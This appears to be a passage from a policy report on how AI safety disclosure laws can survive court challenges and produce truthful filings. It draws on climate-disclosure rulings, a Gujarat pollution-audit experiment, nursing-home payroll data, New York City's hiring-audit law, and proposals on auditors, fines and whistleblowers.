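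The same court made a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, in a case about two climate laws. It allowed California to make large companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it held that California probably could not require reports on the emissions of suppliers and customers, or on companies' financial risks from climate change, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Companies had to file their first emissions reports the next day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

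An AI law that required counts would probably be easier to defend in court than one that required opinions. A statement like "We made 200 attempts and four succeeded" resembles a company's report of its own emissions. A required assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is more like the climate risk reports that the court blocked. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of such assessments, so a company could use the climate decision to challenge it. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company choose its own framework and methods, and that a dangerous product is a more traditional subject for disclosure than climate policy.

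The most relevant AI case is still undecided. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming the law violates its right to free speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

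xAI appealed, and asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse that decision. The court had not published a ruling as of November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. Even if the state wins, the summaries may not reveal much. An illustrator could find out which dataset a company used and when it collected the data, but not necessarily whether a particular drawing was in it.

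### Is confidential filing legally safer?

Confidential filings protect trade secrets better than public ones, because a secret keeps most of its value if only a regulator learns it. But a promise of confidentiality can limit what the government does later. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that pesticide companies had submitted to EPA. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not if companies had submitted the data knowing that EPA could release it. An AI law should therefore specify from the start which fields will become public and when.

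Confidentiality helps less against a free speech claim. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their products might expose children to harmful material. The reports would have gone only to the state, on request. The court still found the requirement likely unconstitutional, because it required businesses to form and express opinions about controversial content, whether or not those opinions were published.

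The Supreme Court was also skeptical of confidential filing in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), which concerned a California rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the state. California had promised to keep the names secret but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 donor forms online. The Court struck down the rule because the state collected the names from every charity and rarely used them to investigate fraud.

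That case involved people's freedom to support a cause privately, which is very different from a company's count of failed safety tests. But it suggests that a state should be able to explain how it will use each field, even one that nobody else will see. Moving a questionable field from the public tier to the regulator's would reduce the commercial harm, but a court might still strike it down. Changing the field from an opinion to a fact might do more to help it survive a legal challenge.

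Lawmakers can also limit the damage if they lose in court. The climate ruling left the reports on companies' own emissions in force while blocking the others. An AI law could put counts and risk assessments in separate provisions and state that each should remain in force if a court blocks the other. Developers might then still have to file their test results even if a court blocked the risk assessments.

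## What makes companies report truthfully?

Companies can enter false information even when a law defines the right fields. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator. Under rules that looked strict, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

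But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that qualified for this kind of audit. They chose about half at random and changed four things:

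1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked factories under the old rules. The table shows roughly what share of readings were within the legal limits:

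| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false "compliant" readings by about 80 percent but did not end false reporting. Under the old rules, 73 percent of auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. Under the new rules, 39 percent of auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks.

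Factories under the new rules also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Both groups faced the same penalties, but the new rules made the regulator more likely to learn how much a factory really polluted.

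Differences between audit firms can't explain the result, because 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and those 15 reported higher pollution under the new rules.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group received all four. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but they also argue that the changes depended on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because factories could choose whom to hire. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring would still have a reason to invent the numbers.

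### Payroll records in nursing homes

Regulators can also take figures from records that a company keeps for another purpose. Medicare rates American nursing homes partly on how many nurses and aides they have. Until 2018, it relied on the homes' unverified reports of staffing in the two weeks before an inspection, and some homes could guess when inspectors were coming. It then switched to daily payroll records.

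KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared the two sources for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll data, with an average decrease of 12 percent. Medicare discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. An industry representative said it was like comparing Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures.

These are fair objections to treating the whole 12 percent as exaggeration, because some homes did have more staff before an inspection. *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2019) describes a study of a year of payroll records from more than 15,000 homes, which showed staffing rising around inspections and then returning to normal. The researchers thought that this temporary increase and the old system of self-reporting both probably contributed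 to the gap. Either way, the old figures misled families about staffing in an ordinary week.

Daily records also revealed problems that no one had asked the homes about. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes had at least one day with no registered nurse at work. But an honest company can benefit from a record that others believe. The payroll records of one home in Ithaca, New York, showed about the same staffing as it had reported before.

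Medicare also penalized nursing homes that withheld the records. In July 2018, it gave its lowest staffing rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. These homes had gone too many days without a registered nurse, filed data that Medicare couldn't verify, or filed nothing. Missing data didn't help them, just as it doesn't help power plants that must file high substitute values when a monitor fails.

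Payroll data still need checking. *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the evidence did not support some of the nurse hours that nursing homes had reported for March 2024. Other measures of nursing home quality are even less reliable. David Grabowski, who helped study the payroll data, told McKnight’s (*Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*) that homes report most of these measures themselves and that Medicare rarely audits figures such as the rate of pressure ulcers.

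AI developers have some records that could serve the same purpose as payrolls. In the hypothetical filing from the start of this reference, Developer A reported 20 attempts at a hacking task, with a spending limit of $10 each, so the attempts could have cost at most $200. If A's computing bill for the test was $550, an auditor should ask about the other $350, which would pay for at least 35 more attempts. There might be an innocent explanation, such as time spent fixing the test software. The bill is better evidence if A rents its computers, because the cloud company has its own copy, whereas a company that owns its computers controls both the filing and the record behind it.

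### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

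*Null Compliance* (2024) found that few employers published audit reports or the notices they must give job applicants. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as an applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance". When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

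The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This might have made financial sense. The maximum fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published report showing bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

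The city could not easily discover this because it relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know how an employer uses its software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the state comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they examined the same 32. When the staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

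It is easier to tell whom frontier AI laws cover, because computing power and revenue are easier to check than how much weight a manager gives to a score. But developers still decide which of their own safety requirements apply to a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. If they had to file an answer for every requirement, even if it was "not applicable", leaving one out would be a violation and outsiders could see who had claimed an exemption. The Gujarat experiment shows that such a rule would need enforcement. About three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year, and those that didn't file usually said they weren't eligible. The new rules for auditors did not change this.

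### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but its payment system resembles the old one in Gujarat. The main alternative comes from ARI, whose proposed federal law would start with government examiners and bring in private verifiers only once enough good ones existed:

| | Voluntary audit | Illinois | ARI's final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
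| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer chooses one for each type of risk and the government assigns another |
| Who pays | Whoever the contract says | The developer | Developers, through a fund that the regulator runs |
| Protection against leniency | The auditor's reputation | A legal duty to audit, with a redacted public report | Limits on income from one developer, rotation and government inspections |
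| Main weakness | The developer can limit the questions or refuse an audit | A lenient auditor may win more business | There may not be enough auditors |

A marked difference between the findings of ARI's two verifiers would trigger a review, a check much like the one in Gujarat. But developers would still choose half of the verifiers, so a verifier assigned to a company this year might go easy on that company in the hope of being chosen next year. Rotation would reduce that temptation, but Gujarat's auditors also had to rotate, so it may not be enough.

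Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for favorable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They say it is urgent to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The Gujarat results are a good reason to start with a common fund.

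States have mostly begun with auditors' qualifications. In 2026 California passed laws to develop standards for AI auditors and to ban unregistered ones, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Registration could exclude incompetent auditors, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself, because the auditors who filed false readings in Gujarat were already certified.

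The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, also expects auditors to protect their reputations. It cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, so concern for reputation does not always prevent bad audits.

The strongest objection to mandatory independent audits is that few people can do them. ARI says that no healthy market of verifiers exists today. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked for the factories in the first year of the experiment, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few organizations that know how to examine them. This makes some safeguards hard to apply, such as a rule that no auditor may earn more than 20 percent of its income from one developer. With six developers covered by the law, an auditor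 that did no other work would need at least five of them as clients, so the same few auditors would see the secrets of competing developers.

Government examiners would avoid the conflict of interest created by fees but would have to come from the same small pool of experts. ARI thinks the government could develop enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously. A law that demanded full audits immediately might therefore produce cheap, superficial ones. A price below the cost of the work, as in Gujarat, would be one warning sign, so auditors should have to disclose their fees and hours.

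### Random checks of raw logs

A regulator can also check a small sample of filings itself. Suppose a developer files 30 test results a year and three are false. If inspectors compare a random six of the 30 with the raw logs, they have about a 50 percent chance of picking at least one false result. If the developer files three false results every year for three years, the chance rises to about 88 percent. Both figures assume that the inspectors recognize any false result they pick.

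Gujarat provides the best evidence for this approach, although re-checks were only one of the changes made there. In New York City, two teams read the same 32 audits and one found at least 17 times as many potential problems as the other, so results can depend heavily on the inspector. Advance notice also matters. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their equipment more carefully that day, but they did not know when a re-check was coming.

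The main objection is that a developer could delete a bad run before an inspector asked for it. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the test software to register each run with the regulator as it starts, before anyone knows the result. The inspector could then ask for the log of any registered run and treat a missing log as a violation. Developers run many trial versions while building a test, so they would need a way to label these runs in advance, and inspectors would need to check that developers weren't using the label to hide failures.

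To protect any trade secrets or dangerous instructions in the logs, inspectors could read the sample at the company. This would slow them down but leave fewer copies to steal.

### Signed statements by executives

Requiring a senior executive to sign the filing is a cheaper option. The signature makes a named person responsible for a false statement, and a cautious executive may ask staff for evidence before signing. ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework and would penalize knowingly false statements.

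Disclosure laws offer little evidence that certification makes companies report truthfully. Mortgage lenders must certify their files, but they also face automatic checks and bank examiners, so it is hard to tell how much certification contributes to accuracy. Hospitals must affirm that their price files are accurate and complete, but employers and health plans still find errors in them.

An executive can honestly sign a false filing if someone lower down left out the bad results. Requiring proof that the executive knew the filing was false before imposing a penalty would protect careless companies, while punishing every mistake would be unfair to a company that runs thousands of tests. A narrower statement would help. "This filing lists every run of the test between March 1 and April 13" is easier for staff to check, and harder to excuse if false, than "this filing is accurate to the best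 of my knowledge." The executive could also sign each decision that a safety requirement did not apply.

### Fines that grow with the company

The maximum state fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.005 percent of a developer's annual revenue if it takes in $20 billion. At 3 percent of revenue, the rate in the EU's AI Act, the same company could face a fine of $600 million. A fine tied to revenue is harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business, and it would not ruin a smaller developer.

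None of the cases here tests whether larger fines make filings more accurate. New York City's experience suggests that small fines can fail, since an employer could risk less by hiding an audit than by publishing it. But Gujarat got better reports without raising penalties on factories. If a company has a 5 percent chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000. Raising the chance to 50 percent increases the expected cost to $500,000, as would multiplying the fine by ten. Regulators would probably need both larger fines and a higher chance of detection, because a company with billions of dollars at stake in a model release could easily accept either expected cost.

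A larger fine also gives the company more reason to fight. It may hire better lawyers, interpret every definition narrowly and tell staff to put less in writing. This is especially likely if the law punishes the company for what it reports and not just for failing to report it.

### How a penalty can discourage companies from looking

Suppose a law fined developers $100,000 for every incident they reported. A developer whose agents caused 80 incidents would pay $8 million if it monitored all of its runs. If it monitored a random 10 percent, it would find about eight incidents and pay about $800,000. Monitoring less would save the company about $7.2 million and improve its public record.

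A company that reports truthfully can still benefit from not looking for problems. *Null Compliance* describes how New York employers had a strong incentive not to audit their software, since an audit could create evidence against them. Arnold and Llerena made a similar point about state AI laws that require companies to report any risk assessment they happen to do.

ARI proposes that developers should not be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and that they should be protected if they find and correct their own filing errors in good faith. The law could then punish late, missing and false reports. It would also need to set a minimum level of monitoring, because a company could otherwise avoid penalties for late reports by not monitoring at all.

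Regulators could go further by assuming that incidents are more common in unmonitored activity. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 of its 100,000 runs and finds eight incidents. If the regulator assumed that the other 90,000 had twice the incident rate, it would publish an estimate of 152 incidents. The developer could expect to lower this to about 80 by monitoring every run. The rule would need a minimum assumed rate for companies that found no incidents, since doubling a rate of zero has no effect. The regulator should also clearly state that the published figure is partly an assumption.

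If reporting an incident gave a company immunity, it could act recklessly and then escape the consequences by reporting what happened. ARI's proposal avoids this by leaving companies liable under other laws, but a company may then fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI will probably make other developers' lawyers more cautious about what they volunteer. A compromise would reduce the penalty for misconduct that a company promptly reports and increase it for misconduct that it hides. This would weaken, but not remove, the incentive to stay ignorant.

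### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know about test runs or incidents that a company left out of its disclosures. In the New York hiring study, researchers learned of the unpublished audits from people in the auditing industry and could not have discovered them from the employers' websites. ARI would protect whistleblowers by law and let their reports trigger a special examination.

California's SB 53 already offers whistleblowers some protection. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law's special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that someone had deleted failed tests might not qualify.

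Companies can reasonably worry that employees will misunderstand what they see or reveal trade secrets. A secure channel to the regulator would remove much of the risk to trade secrets, and the regulator could check an employee's allegation against the company's logs before acting. Standard filings would make allegations easier to check. If an employee reports seeing 60 attempts and the filing lists 20, an investigator has something definite to look for.

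Whistleblower protection works only if someone knows about a problem and is willing to risk their career to report it. In a small field, a person could win a retaliation case and still struggle to find another job. Regulators should treat whistleblower reports as an addition to routine checks, since regulators can't know how many people have stayed silent.

### Paying outsiders to read the filings

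Someone also has to analyze the data. The New York study relied on students working for extra course credit. If each student completed all four assigned searches and took the full half hour for each, they spent 310 hours helping to find 18 audit reports, about 17 hours per report. Because the city had no central collection of audits, the students spent time searching that they could have spent checking the reports' contents.

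A public repository would reduce the cost of research but not eliminate it. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are. A law could instead require each developer to pay a small fee. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $2 million a year, several times the low estimate for a limited audit.

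There is little direct evidence on whether funding researchers to analyze filings improves reporting. Journalists and academics began studying nursing home payroll records as soon as Medicare published them, so some analysis would happen without grants. Grants would be most useful for dull work that rarely makes news, such as comparing corrected filings with the originals. But researchers who depend on a fund may avoid offending whoever controls it, just as auditors may avoid offending their clients. Developers should therefore have no say in who gets the money, and the regulator should not be able to cut off a researcher for criticizing its enforcement.
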